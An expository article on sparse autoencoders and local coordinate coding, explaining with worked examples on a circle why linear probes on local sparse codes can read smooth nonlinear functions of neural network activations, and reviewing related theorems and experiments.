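# Local sparse codes, linear readability and sparse autoencoder features

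## What are sparse codes, feature manifolds and linear readability?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal values of a larger one. It rewrites each vector of those values as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. The list of weights is called a sparse code. People who study how language models work use these codes because single entries are often easier to interpret than single neurons. To find out what the original vector or its code contains, they commonly test how well a linear function of it predicts some property of the input. A property that can be predicted well this way is linearly readable. One can then ask whether writing a vector as a sparse code makes more of its content linearly readable.

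Suppose a network stores an angle θ as the pair (cos θ, sin θ). The pair determines θ, so it also determines every function of θ, including sin 3θ, a wave that rises and falls three times per turn. This wave equals 3 sin θ − 4 sin³ θ, a cubic in the second coordinate. A linear function of the pair has the form a + b cos θ + c sin θ, which rises and falls only once per turn. If all angles are equally likely, sin 3θ averages zero, and so does its product with each coordinate. For example, sin θ sin 3θ = ½(cos 2θ − cos 4θ), and both terms average zero over a full turn. Least squares therefore sets a, b and c to zero, so the best linear function of the pair explains none of the variance in sin 3θ. Would a linear function of a sparse code of the same point do better?

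### Activations, probes and manifolds

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input position, which in a language model is one word or word fragment. A feature is a property of the input that an activation encodes, such as the language of a text or the date it mentions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as a function from texts to numbers, so a feature exists whether or not any model computes it. Many papers also call a single unit of an autoencoder a feature, so readers can confuse what the input contains with what the autoencoder learned.

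A linear probe is a function w·x + c of an activation x. A researcher fits the weights w and the constant c to labelled examples, then tests the probe on new ones. The test score is often R², the share of the label's variance that the probe predicts. On the circle, R² is 1 for sin θ and 0 for sin 3θ.

When a property varies continuously, the activations trace a smooth curve or surface called a feature manifold. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) distinguishes two ways to count a manifold's dimensions in brain recordings. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of continuous variables that can locate a point on the manifold, while the embedding dimension is the number of dimensions the manifold occupies in the surrounding space. A flat ring has intrinsic dimension one and embedding dimension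 two. If the ring bends out of its plane, one angle still locates every point, but the embedding dimension rises to three or more.

The embedding dimension matters because it limits what a linear probe can read. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) illustrates this with a quantity t between 0 and 1. If later layers need only t, a simple arc is enough. If they need every polynomial in t up to degree p, the network can store t, t², t³ and so on along separate directions, and the curve then spans p + 2 dimensions.

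The same trick would solve the circle problem. A network that stored (cos θ, sin θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ) would still trace a closed loop with one intrinsic dimension, and a probe could read sin 3θ straight from the last coordinate. Something like this seems to happen with the months of the year. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months occur together in text depends mainly on the time between them. From this they derive that word vectors for the months should have coordinates proportional to cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ and so on, with amplitudes that shrink as the frequency rises. How much of a function like sin 3θ is linearly readable in a real model therefore depends partly on how strongly the model stores the higher frequencies, with the flat circle as the extreme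 case where it stores none, and on whether they stand out from everything else in the activation.

The days of the week are the standard example of a circular feature in a language model. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found them arranged in calendar order around a circle. Papers differ on the shape for years. Engels and colleagues plot the years of the twentieth century as a circle, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, describe a U shape, and Modell and colleagues see a curve that weaves through three dimensions. These are probably views of one bent curve from different sides, since a flat plot hides any bend in the third dimension. Numbers are a better example of a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language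 Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent them on a generalized helix. An ordinary helix is a circle plus a straight axis, so a probe along the axis reads position and a probe across it reads phase.

The word "manifold" is used loosely for some of these structures. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call this usage "partly convention" and "partly hope", and say that nobody has settled whether real activations meet the strict mathematical definition. The weekdays may not meet it. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) conclude that they behave more like seven discrete states placed around a circle than like a continuous ring. The circle problem remains even with seven equally spaced points, because sin 3θ is still uncorrelated with both coordinates.

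### Dictionaries, sparse codes and sparse autoencoders

A dictionary is a learned set of vectors for rebuilding data, and each vector in it is an atom. Given atoms a₁, …, aₘ, a code for the activation x is a list of weights z₁, …, zₘ such that

x ≈ z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ.

The dictionary usually has many more atoms than x has dimensions, so many different codes rebuild the same x, and a rule has to choose among them. Sparse coding picks a code with few nonzero weights. The classical method finds the weights, and during training the atoms too, by minimising

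‖x − Σⱼ zⱼaⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much error the method will accept for a sparser code. Counting the nonzero weights would measure sparsity more directly, but the count changes in jumps and gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so the penalty usually sums the weights' absolute values instead. Halving every weight and doubling the length of every atom would lower this penalty without making the code any sparser. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual remedy is to hold every atom at length 1.

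None of this began with language models. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, trace a line of work that applied sparse coding to word vectors for about a decade before autoencoders took over. The change was largely one of cost. Classical sparse coding solves a fresh optimisation problem for every x, which is too slow for the billions of activations that a language model produces. An SAE instead learns an encoder that computes the code in one step, and a decoder that rebuilds the activation from it:

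z = ReLU(Wx + b)  (encoder)

x̂ = Az  (decoder)

Here A is the matrix whose columns are the atoms, W is a second learned matrix, b is a vector of learned offsets, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Many implementations also add a constant vector to x̂. Training minimises the same two terms as before, averaged over many activations. The variance explained is the share of the activations' variance that x̂ reproduces.

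ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, and two variants change that step. TopK keeps the k largest entries of Wx + b and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the number of active atoms in advance. It also removes the need for the penalty on absolute values, which tends to push weights below their proper size. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each atom, keeps an entry unchanged if it exceeds the threshold, and otherwise sets it to zero.

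Each entry of Wx + b is a linear function of the activation x, much like a probe. The only nonlinear step in an SAE is the one that sets some entries to zero. Without that step, the code would be a linear function of x, and so would any probe on the code, so no code could make sin 3θ linearly readable.

### Superposition, and three claims about linearity

If a model gave each feature its own perpendicular direction, an activation with 4,000 dimensions could hold at most 4,000 features. According to the superposition hypothesis, models store far more by adding together directions that overlap slightly, which works because only a few features are present in any one input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gave the idea its current form. Barez and colleagues stress that it is still a hypothesis for large language models, but it is the main reason to expect a dictionary with more atoms than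 dimensions to contain meaningful features.

Superposition also pulls apart three claims that often travel together under the word "linear":

- The feature has a direction: when it is present with strength f, it contributes f·v to the activation, for some fixed vector v.
- The feature is linearly readable from the activation: some probe w·x + c predicts f with small error.
- The feature is linearly readable from a code of the activation: some probe u·z + c predicts f with small error.

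*Toy Models of Superposition* goes almost directly from features having directions to features being readable, stating that linear representations make features "linearly accessible". Garg and colleagues show that this step can fail, because a probe for one feature also responds to every other feature whose direction overlaps with the probe, and these unwanted responses add up.

A feature can have its own direction without being exactly readable by a linear probe. For example, an activation of two numbers can carry three features whose directions have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, with at most one feature present at a time, at a strength between 0 and 1. The three directions sum to zero, so a linear probe whose output rises with one feature must fall with at least one of the others. When reading the strength of the first feature, the smallest worst-case error any linear probe can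 achieve is 1/6. The probe that achieves it outputs 5/6 when that feature is fully present, −1/6 when another is fully present, and 1/6 when the activation is zero. A nonlinear rule can recover the strength without error because the three directions are distinct.

An SAE can take the same activation as input, with the three directions as its atoms, W = Aᵀ and b = 0. When the first feature is fully present, Wx is (1, −½, −½), and ReLU turns this into (1, 0, 0). The first entry of the code exactly equals the strength of the first feature. So a feature can be linearly readable from the code even when it isn't linearly readable from the activation.

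Garg and colleagues work out how many dimensions are needed to read N features linearly when at most k of them are present at once. If any method of reading is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(N/k) is enough. Linear probes need at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(N/k) dimensions, and k² log N is enough. Doubling k therefore roughly doubles the dimensions required when any method is allowed, and roughly quadruples them for linear probes. In both cases the requirement grows only logarithmically with N, so linear reading is compatible with heavy superposition as long as few features are present at once.

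A linear probe can also read a feature that the model does not store along a single direction. In one model studied in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a linear probe reads the number of characters in the current line of text with an R² of 0.985. The activations follow a helix-like curve through about six dimensions rather than a straight line, and the probe succeeds because the curve advances steadily along one of those dimensions. Engels and colleagues call their circles linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and non-linear in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension. Both uses are reasonable, so calling a feature "linear" is ambiguous unless the sense is specified.

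Anything linearly readable from the activation is also linearly readable from the code of an accurate SAE, unless the probe depends on something that the reconstruction drops. This is because the reconstruction x̂ is a linear function of z, so a probe w on the activation can be converted into a probe on the code by giving atom j the weight w·aⱼ. The outputs of the two probes differ by at most the length of w times the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖. However, something linearly readable from the code may not be linearly readable from the activation, as the three directions showed.

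An SAE with four atoms, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), again with W the transpose of A and b = 0, encodes a point on the circle as the positive and negative parts of cos θ and of sin θ. At most two of the four weights are nonzero and the reconstruction is perfect, but a linear probe on this code still has an R² of 0 for sin 3θ. The first weight, for instance, is ½(cos θ + |cos θ|). The cos θ part is uncorrelated with sin 3θ, as before. The |cos θ| part takes equal values at opposite points of the circle, where sin 3θ takes opposite values, so their product averages to zero. The same argument covers the other three weights.

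The argument applies to an atom in any direction, so even a thousand atoms spaced around the circle would leave R² at 0 if each were active over exactly half of it. Neither a perfect reconstruction nor a large dictionary therefore guarantees that a probe can read sin 3θ. Raising R² requires changing how much of the circle each atom is active over. With b below zero, an atom responds only on a shorter arc around its own direction, so a probe can begin to treat different parts of the circle separately. The 2009 theorem concerns local codes of this kind, in which only atoms near the data point receive weight.

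## Why does a smooth nonlinear function become linear in a local code?

We can place twelve reference points on the circle, 30 degrees apart, and describe every other point by its two neighbours. A point halfway between them gets weight ½ on each, and a point closer to one neighbour gets more weight on that one. The code has twelve entries, at most two of them nonzero. A linear probe on this code assigns a number to each reference point and interpolates between neighbours, so it can produce any curve made of twelve nearly straight pieces. One such curve rises and falls three times per turn and stays fairly close to sin 3θ, which no linear function of the two original coordinates can follow at all.

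*Nonlinear Learning using Local Coordinate Coding* (Yu, Zhang and Gong, 2009) turns this kind of interpolation into a general method for high-dimensional data, called local coordinate coding. The paper bounds the error for any smooth function and any code. A longer version, *High Dimensional Nonlinear Learning using Local Coordinate Coding* (Yu and Zhang, 2009), contains the proofs.

### Smoothness, anchor points and weights

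The bound applies to functions that are not too steep and do not curve too sharply. Yu and Zhang call a function f (α, β, p)-Lipschitz smooth, with p above 0 and at most 1, if every pair of points x and x′ satisfies

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ α‖x′ − x‖

|f(x′) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·(x′ − x)| ≤ β‖x′ − x‖^(1+p).

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient, the vector of slopes of f at x. The constant α limits how steep f can be. The second inequality limits how quickly f separates from its tangent at x, the linear function with the same value and slopes there. If f has bounded second derivatives, p can be 1 and β can be half the largest second derivative in any direction.

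A coordinate coding consists of a set C of anchor points and a rule that gives each data point x a weight γ_v(x) on each anchor v. The weights may be negative, but they must add up to one. The reconstruction of x is the weighted sum of the anchors,

γ(x) = Σ γ_v(x) v.

Requiring the weights to sum to one makes the code independent of where the origin lies. If every data point and every anchor moves by the same vector t, the reconstruction moves by t times the sum of the weights, so it moves by the same amount as the data only when that sum is one. Some later methods also rule out negative weights. *Your Data Manifold is Secretly a Reward Model* (2026), a paper on video generation, does this by computing the weights with a softmax, whose outputs are positive and add up to one.

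Nothing in this definition makes a code local. To find local codes in practice, Yu and Zhang minimise, averaged over the data,

‖x − Σ γ_v v‖² + μ Σ |γ_v| ‖v − x‖².

This is the sparse coding objective, except that the penalty on each weight grows with the squared distance between the anchor and the data point. A distant anchor is therefore used only if it greatly improves the reconstruction. The usual procedure alternates between finding the weights with the anchors fixed and moving the anchors with the weights fixed. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) notes that the objective is a practical heuristic for the theoretical bound and differs slightly from it.

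Mueller, Murphy and Tasissa (2024), in *Locality Regularized Reconstruction*, showed which anchors such a penalty selects when the weights are non-negative and add up to one. They used the Delaunay triangulation, which divides the region between the anchors into triangles (or simplices, their higher-dimensional counterparts) so that no anchor lies inside the circle or sphere through the corners of any one of them. In d dimensions, the best code uses at most d + 1 anchors, and if the penalty is small enough, these are corners of the simplex that contains the data point. A linear probe on the code then interpolates across each simplex. The proof assumes that no d + 2 anchors lie on a common sphere, which rules out four or more anchors on one circle in the plane. For a data point on that circle, the choice of anchors is still clear, because the closest point that non-negative weights can reach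 lies on the chord between its two neighbouring anchors.

### The linearization lemma

For any coordinate coding, any (α, β, p)-Lipschitz smooth f and any x,

|f(x) − Σ γ_v(x) f(v)| ≤ α‖x − γ(x)‖ + β Σ |γ_v(x)| ‖v − γ(x)‖^(1+p).

The sum Σ γ_v(x) f(v) is a linear function of the code, so the left-hand side is the error of one particular linear probe. The proof takes four steps. Write x′ for the reconstruction γ(x) and γ_v for γ_v(x). By the triangle inequality, the error is at most

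|f(x) − f(x′)| + |f(x′) − Σ γ_v f(v)|.

Because the weights add up to one, f(x′) equals Σ γ_v f(x′). The expression therefore equals

|f(x) − f(x′)| + |Σ γ_v (f(v) − f(x′))|.

Next comes the step that makes the lemma useful. The weighted sum of the differences v − x′ is zero, because Σ γ_v v is x′ by definition and Σ γ_v x′ is also x′. Its product with any fixed vector is zero too, so one can subtract the gradient terms inside the sum without changing anything:

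|f(x) − f(x′)| + |Σ γ_v (f(v) − f(x′) − ∇f(x′)·(v − x′))|.

The first smoothness inequality limits |f(x) − f(x′)| to α‖x − x′‖, and the second limits each bracket to β‖v − x′‖^(1+p). Multiplying each bracket's bound by the absolute value of its weight, summing the results, and adding the first bound gives the lemma.

The α term measures reconstruction and is small when the anchors rebuild x accurately. The β term measures locality. It takes each anchor's distance from the reconstruction, raises it to the power 1 + p, multiplies it by the absolute value of the anchor's weight, and sums the results. An anchor with zero weight adds nothing at any distance. Because the weights enter as absolute values, large positive and negative weights both increase the term, even if they cancel in the reconstruction. A code that combines distant anchors to reconstruct x exactly can therefore still have a large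 bound.

The lemma does not require the code to be sparse or the data to lie on a manifold. A local code tends to be sparse anyway, because few anchors are close to any one point. If f is linear, its tangent is the function itself, so β can be arbitrarily small and only the reconstruction term remains. For example, a linear probe on the activation carries over to a code that reconstructs the activation accurately. If f is curved, the locality term bounds the error that the curvature adds.

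The weights of the probe are the values of f at the anchors. A second function g uses the same code with weights g(v). The anchors and the code can therefore come from unlabelled data, before anyone has decided what to predict. A researcher can fit the probe by least squares without knowing f(v), and its mean squared error on the fitting data will be no larger than that of the probe in the lemma. The probe does not need a separate constant, since adding a constant to every weight adds the same constant to the output.

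The lemma does not cover properties that x does not determine, or functions that jump, such as a label that switches from 0 to 1 at a boundary. A classifier can still produce such a label by taking the sign of a smooth score that is positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other, but the score is close to zero near the boundary, so small errors there can change the label.

### The circle, worked through

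A point on the unit circle has coordinates c = cos θ and s = sin θ, so sin 3θ = 3s − 4s³. Within the unit disc, this cubic has slope 3 − 12s² and second derivative −24s, which are at most 9 and 24 in absolute value. The constants are therefore α = 9, β = 12 and p = 1. The slope is unbounded outside the disc, but this doesn't matter here because the data, the anchors, the reconstructions and the lines between them all stay inside.

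Place N anchors evenly around the circle, one of them at angle zero, and code each point by its two neighbours so that the reconstruction is the nearest point of the chord between them. Let δ be half the angle between neighbouring anchors, or 180/N degrees. A data point halfway between two anchors gets a weight of ½ on each. Its reconstruction is the middle of the chord, at a distance of 1 − cos δ from the point, and both anchors lie sin δ away from the reconstruction. The lemma's bound at a midpoint is therefore

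9(1 − cos δ) + 12 sin² δ.

The probe outputs the average of f at the two anchors, ½ sin 3(θ − δ) + ½ sin 3(θ + δ), which equals cos 3δ · sin 3θ. The actual error is therefore (1 − cos 3δ)|sin 3θ|. With 12 anchors, δ is 15 degrees and cos 3δ is 0.707. At every midpoint |sin 3θ| is also 0.707, so the error is 0.293 × 0.707 = 0.207. The bound is 9 × 0.0341 + 12 × 0.0670 = 1.11.

| Anchors | Worst midpoint error, two neighbours | Bound with α = 9, β = 12 | Bound with α = β = 3 | Worst midpoint error, nearest anchor only |
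|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.207 | 1.11 | 0.303 | 0.707 |
| 24 | 0.070 | 0.28 | 0.077 | 0.383 |
| 48 | 0.019 | 0.07 | 0.019 | 0.195 |

A bound of 1.11 is useless by itself, since a probe that always outputs zero has an error of at most 1. Much of the looseness comes from the formula chosen for f. The data determine f only on the circle, where 3c²s − s³ also equals sin 3θ. Within the disc, the slope of this formula never exceeds 3 and its second derivative in any direction never exceeds 6, so α and β can both be 3. The fourth column shows the resulting bounds. With 48 anchors, the bound is 0.0193 and the actual error is 0.0188, so the lemma can be nearly exact when the formula for f has a small enough slope and second derivatives.

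The last column shows vector quantization, a cruder code that puts a weight of 1 on the nearest anchor and 0 on the rest, so a probe on it produces a step function. Doubling the number of anchors roughly halves the error of this code, but at the finer spacings it cuts the error of the two-neighbour code to about a quarter. In terms of the lemma, vector quantization leaves a reconstruction error proportional to the spacing, while interpolating along the chord between two anchors reduces that error to the order of the spacing squared.

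A linear probe for sin 3θ has an R² of 0 on the two original coordinates. On the two-neighbour code with 12 anchors, it reaches about 0.95 when each weight is set to the value of sin 3θ at its anchor. Fitting the weights by least squares raises R² to about 0.99, mainly by making every weight about a fifth larger, which compensates for the straight lines between anchors cutting off the bulges of the wave.

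The same twelve-anchor code fails completely on sin 6θ. This wave is zero at every multiple of 30 degrees, which is where the anchors are, so the probe in the lemma outputs zero everywhere. Refitting the probe does not help, because each entry of the code is symmetric about its own anchor and sin 6θ is antisymmetric about it. Their product therefore averages to zero, and the best linear probe has an R² of exactly 0. With 24 anchors, a probe reads sin 6θ about as well as it read sin 3θ with 12. The same code can be used for every smooth function, but how accurately a probe reads a given function depends on how much that function varies between neighbouring anchors.

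### How many anchors a manifold needs

A grid of anchors through a space of 4,000 dimensions would be impossibly large. The manifold theorem shows that the anchors only have to cover the part of the space where the data lie. Yu and Zhang call a set M a p-smooth manifold of intrinsic dimension m if each point x of M has an m-dimensional plane through it such that every other point x′ of M lies within c‖x′ − x‖^(1+p) of that plane. The constant c measures how sharply M bends. For the unit circle with p = 1, c is ½.

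As *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* notes, this definition of a manifold differs from the traditional one. It is looser in that any finite set of separate points qualifies, with m = 0 and a large enough c. The theorem therefore also covers the days of the week, even if a language model stores them as seven isolated points rather than a continuous ring.

The covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of points of M such that every point of M lies within ε of one of them. It grows at most like ε^(−m). The theorem states that for any ε there is a coding with at most (1 + m)N(ε) anchors for which the right-hand side of the lemma, averaged over the data, is at most

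[αc + (1 + √m + 2^(1+p)√m)β] ε^(1+p).

The proof constructs the code from N(ε) centres that cover M. At each centre u it adds m more anchors, u + v₁(u), …, u + v_m(u), where the v_j(u) are mutually perpendicular steps of length ε along the plane at u. To code a data point x, the construction finds the nearest centre u and projects x onto the plane there. The coordinates of the projection become the weights on the m extra anchors, and the weight on u is set so that all the weights sum to one. All other anchors get zero weight.

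At most m + 1 weights are nonzero. The reconstruction is the projection of x onto the plane, so its error is at most cε^(1+p). All the anchors used lie within 2ε of the reconstruction. Since the projection is no further from u than x is, the squares of the m coordinates sum to at most 1, so their absolute values sum to at most √m. The weight on u is then at most 1 + √m in absolute value. Substituting these bounds into the lemma gives the constants in the theorem.

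The statement wrongly places all the anchors on the manifold. The centres are on it, but a step along the tangent plane usually leaves a curved manifold. On the unit circle, the anchor u + v₁(u) is √(1 + ε²) from the middle, just outside the circle. The error bound still holds, because f is smooth on the whole space and the lemma allows anchors anywhere. But α and β must then also hold slightly off the manifold, and the proof does not show that anchors on the manifold alone are always enough. They are enough on the circle, as the two-neighbour code shows.

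The theorem's constants are also loose. With the gentler formula for sin 3θ, the bound on the circle is 19.5ε². Guaranteeing an error of 0.1 from this bound takes 44 centres and 88 anchors in all, while the two-neighbour code achieves the same accuracy with 21 anchors. The main result is how the error and the number of anchors scale with ε. When p = 1, the error shrinks as ε² and the number of anchors grows as ε^(−m), so halving the error multiplies the anchors by about 2^(m/2), which is 1.4 for m = 1 and 32 for m = 10. The dimension of the surrounding space does not appear in the bound.

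### How many labelled examples the probe needs

Nobody usually knows the values f(v), so the probe has to learn its weights from n labelled examples. Yu and Zhang analyse ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared weights to the training loss. They assume a convex loss whose slope has a fixed limit, as in logistic regression. For a bounded f, the expected loss of the fitted probe exceeds that of f by at most the order of

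√(ε^(−m)/n) + ε^(1+p).

The square root grows with the number of weights to estimate and shrinks with the number of labels, while ε^(1+p) is the error of the code. A finer covering lowers one and raises the other. They balance when ε is n^(−1/(2+2p+m)), which gives an excess loss of order

n^(−(1+p)/(2+2p+m)).

With p = 1, this is n^(−2/5) for a curve (m = 1) and n^(−1/7) for a ten-dimensional manifold (m = 10). Ignoring constants, the excess with a million labels is about 0.004 on the curve and 0.14 on the ten-dimensional manifold. Halving it takes about 5.7 times as many labels on the curve and 128 times as many on the ten-dimensional manifold.

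No method can avoid this if it assumes only smoothness. *Local polynomial regression on unknown manifolds* (Bickel and Li, 2007) cites the classical result that, for functions of smoothness r in D dimensions, no estimator can guarantee an error that falls faster than n^(−r/(2r+D)). Setting r = 1 + p and replacing D by m gives the exponent of local coordinate coding. *Minimax Optimal Regression over Sobolev Spaces via Laplacian Eigenmaps on Neighborhood Graphs* (2021) gives the matching rate for squared error, n^(−2r/(2r+m)).

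Like local coordinate coding, ordinary local linear regression benefits from a low intrinsic dimension. It fits a separate linear function around each query point, and Bickel and Li showed that it adapts to the dimension of the manifold without needing to locate the manifold first. In one of their simulations, a single hidden variable determined all three predictors, and regression on all three did almost as well as regression on the hidden variable alone. Local coordinate coding differs by using one linear fit, shared by the whole data set, in place of many local ones.

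### Functions that vary too much

A linear probe on a local code is one of a family of methods that learn mostly from nearby examples. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux studied the limits of this family in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*. Their main example is a kernel machine, a weighted sum of bumps, usually Gaussian, centred on training examples. One can read it as a linear probe on a code in which each entry measures closeness to one centre.

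They start from the known fact that, in one dimension, a weighted sum of k Gaussians of equal width, plus a constant, crosses zero at most 2k times. If the function to be learned changes sign 2k times along some straight line, the machine therefore needs at least k Gaussians, however simple the pattern of changes. A similar limit applies to the two-neighbour code on the circle. Its probe can change sign at most once between neighbouring anchors, so a function with 2k sign changes per turn needs at least 2k anchors.

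The number of variations in a function can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The parity function takes d bits and outputs 1 if an even number of them are 1, and −1 otherwise. Its inputs are the corners of a d-dimensional cube, and flipping any bit flips the output, so every corner's nearest neighbours have the opposite label. Bengio and colleagues proved that Gaussians of one width, centred on corners of the cube, need at least 2^(d−1) nonzero weights to get every corner right, which is 524,288 for 20 bits. Extra unlabelled data may not help much, because they also proved that, for a family of methods that spread labels between neighbouring points, the number of separate regions with a constant predicted label cannot exceed the number of labelled examples.

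Even functions without such extreme variation require many more examples as the dimension grows. For standard kernel regression, Bengio and colleagues calculate that if n₁ examples achieve some level of error in one dimension, achieving the same error in d dimensions takes on the order of n₁^((4+d)/5) examples. A problem that took 100 examples in one dimension would take about 400,000 in ten. The relevant dimension is again that of the manifold. They also find that methods for learning the shape of a d-dimensional manifold from neighbouring points need at least d + 1 examples for each nearly flat patch, which matches the 1 + m anchors per centre in the manifold theorem.

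These limits apply to methods that assume only smoothness, and do not mean the functions themselves are hard. Parity depends only on the sum of the bits, and a short computer program can evaluate it for any d. If the centres of the Gaussians may lie anywhere, d + 1 Gaussians are enough, so even within this family the number needed depends heavily on where the centres go. Bengio and colleagues conclude that a learner that favours short descriptions could learn parity or a fast sine wave from few examples. A linear probe on a local code has no such preference, so it can only fit regular and irregular functions in the same way, anchor by anchor.

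### Adding tangent directions

One way to save anchors is to let each of them contribute a slope as well as a value. Yu and Zhang (2010), in *Improved Local Coordinate Coding using Local Tangents*, replace f(v) in the lemma by

f(v) + ½∇f(v)·(x − v).

The factor of ½ looks odd, since the tangent at v would use the whole gradient. It comes from a property of quadratic functions: the change from v to x equals x − v times the average of the gradients at the two ends. The term above supplies the half that belongs to v. The half that belongs to x adds up, over all the anchors, to ½∇f(x)·(x − γ(x)), which is zero if the reconstruction is exact. For a general f the error is at most

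½α‖x − γ(x)‖ + ν Σ |γ_v(x)| ‖v − x‖³,

where ν limits how far f departs from quadratic behaviour. The locality term now contains the cube of the distance instead of the square.

The corrected function is still linear in an extended code, which adds the entries γ_v(x)(x − v) to the weights γ_v(x). These entries add d numbers per anchor, one for each dimension of the space. To store fewer, Yu and Zhang keep only m directions at each anchor, which they find by principal component analysis of the nearby data. If the manifold curves, these directions can miss part of x − v, which adds an error of the order of the squared distance. The reconstruction term improves only by the factor of ½, and on a curved manifold it is also of that order. The bound therefore improves much only where the manifold is nearly flat.

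The circle does better than that. Adding one tangent direction per anchor cuts the worst error for sin 3θ from about 0.21 to about 0.03 with 12 anchors, from about 0.070 to about 0.004 with 24, and from about 0.019 to about 0.0005 with 48. Doubling the anchors now cuts the error about eightfold. The curvature adds little error because the reconstruction errors point almost exactly along the radius, and we can extend sin 3θ off the circle so that it stays constant along each radius. Tangents also reduce the error at equal code length, since 12 anchors with tangents use 24 numbers and have an error of 0.03, while 24 plain anchors have an error of 0.070.

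The saving is harder to judge on real images. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Yu and Zhang report an error rate of 1.95% with 512 anchors and tangents, close to the plain code's 1.90% with 4,096 anchors. But the tangent version uses 64 directions per anchor, so its code has 32,768 entries, eight times as many as the plain one. Tangents therefore reduce the computation needed for encoding, which depends on the number of anchors, but they don't make the probe smaller. With 4,096 anchors in both versions, tangents lower the error to 1.64%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they raise accuracy from 72.3% to 74.5% with the same number of anchors.

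Even with tangents, the number of anchors needed grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension m. Where the manifold is flat enough for tangents to give their full benefit, the error shrinks with ε³ rather than ε², so halving the error at m = 10 requires about 10 times as many anchors instead of 32 times as many.

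## When is a sparse code local?

Ordinary sparse coding penalizes a given weight equally whether its atom is near the data point or far from it, whereas in local coordinate coding the penalty grows with the squared distance. Yu and Zhang put both in one family of penalties, in which the distance is raised to the power 1 + p. Setting p = 1 gives the local penalty, and setting p = −1 replaces every distance with 1, which gives ordinary sparse coding. Local codes are usually sparse, but a sparse code can put weight on distant atoms, even when the data lie on a circle.

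When thirteen atoms are spaced evenly around the unit circle, the point opposite each atom lies halfway between two others, because thirteen is odd. Rebuilding that point from its two neighbours takes a weight of 0.515 on each, or 1.030 in total. The atom on the far side of the circle rebuilds it with a single weight of −1. Ordinary sparse coding penalises the total absolute weight, so it describes the point by the atom furthest from it. The distance penalty is 0.06 for the two neighbours and 4 for the far atom, so it favours the neighbours.

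Replacing x by −x and every weight by its negative leaves the ordinary objective unchanged, so the code of −x is minus the code of x. Each entry of the code therefore takes opposite values at opposite points of the circle, while cos 2θ takes equal values there. The product of any entry with cos 2θ averages to zero, so the best linear probe for cos 2θ has an R² of 0, however many atoms the dictionary has and however well they reconstruct the data.

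Ruling out negative weights solves this problem on the circle, because rebuilding a point from its two neighbours then gives the lowest penalty. It does not solve the problem in general, because atoms can differ in length. An atom twice as long as another in the same direction needs only half the weight to make the same contribution, so the ordinary penalty favours long atoms, even for data points that are nowhere near them.

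### The 2009 experiments

Yu and Zhang tested the difference on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up into a spiral in three dimensions. They used ridge regression on the codes of 500 labelled points to learn a nonlinear function on the sheet, and measured the error on another 10,000 points. They first gave sparse coding and local coding the same 128 atoms, chosen at random from the roll. The probe on the sparse code failed to capture the function, and the probe on the local code did much better. Sparse coding put weight on atoms far from the data point, while local coding used only nearby ones. Nearly all of local coding's weights were positive, although the objective didn't require that.

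They then let each method improve its atoms on 50,000 unlabelled points. The local code's error fell further, while the sparse code's stayed high. The first comparison is more informative because the atoms were identical and only the rule for choosing the weights differed. Atoms on the outer turns of the roll are longer than those near the middle, which probably made the sparse code worse.

In three dimensions, a weighted average of the function's values at the nearest labelled points did better on this task than local coding. Local coding did better only after Yu and Zhang added 253 dimensions of random noise, which makes it harder to tell which points are close.

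On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the gap between the two codes was much smaller. Each image was a vector of 784 pixel values, scaled to length 1. Both methods used atoms learned by sparse coding, and a linear classifier then predicted the digit from the code.

| Atoms | Error with sparse code | Error with local code |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2.96% | 2.64% |
| 1,024 | 2.64% | 2.44% |
| 2,048 | 2.16% | 2.08% |
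| 4,096 | 2.02% | 1.90% |

A linear classifier on the raw pixels misclassified 12.0% of the test images. Ordinary sparse coding with 4,096 atoms lowered the error by about ten percentage points, and the distance penalty lowered it by another 0.12. That last difference is 12 of the 10,000 images in the standard test set, and chance could explain it, although the local code had the lower error at all four dictionary sizes. Vector quantization, which uses only the nearest atom, had an error of 3.98%, so using several atoms reduced the error more than adding the distance penalty did.

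Yu and Zhang attribute the small gap to the sparse codes already being fairly local. Only a small share of the nonzero weights fell on atoms further away than average, and most of those weights were negative, as in the thirteen-atom example.

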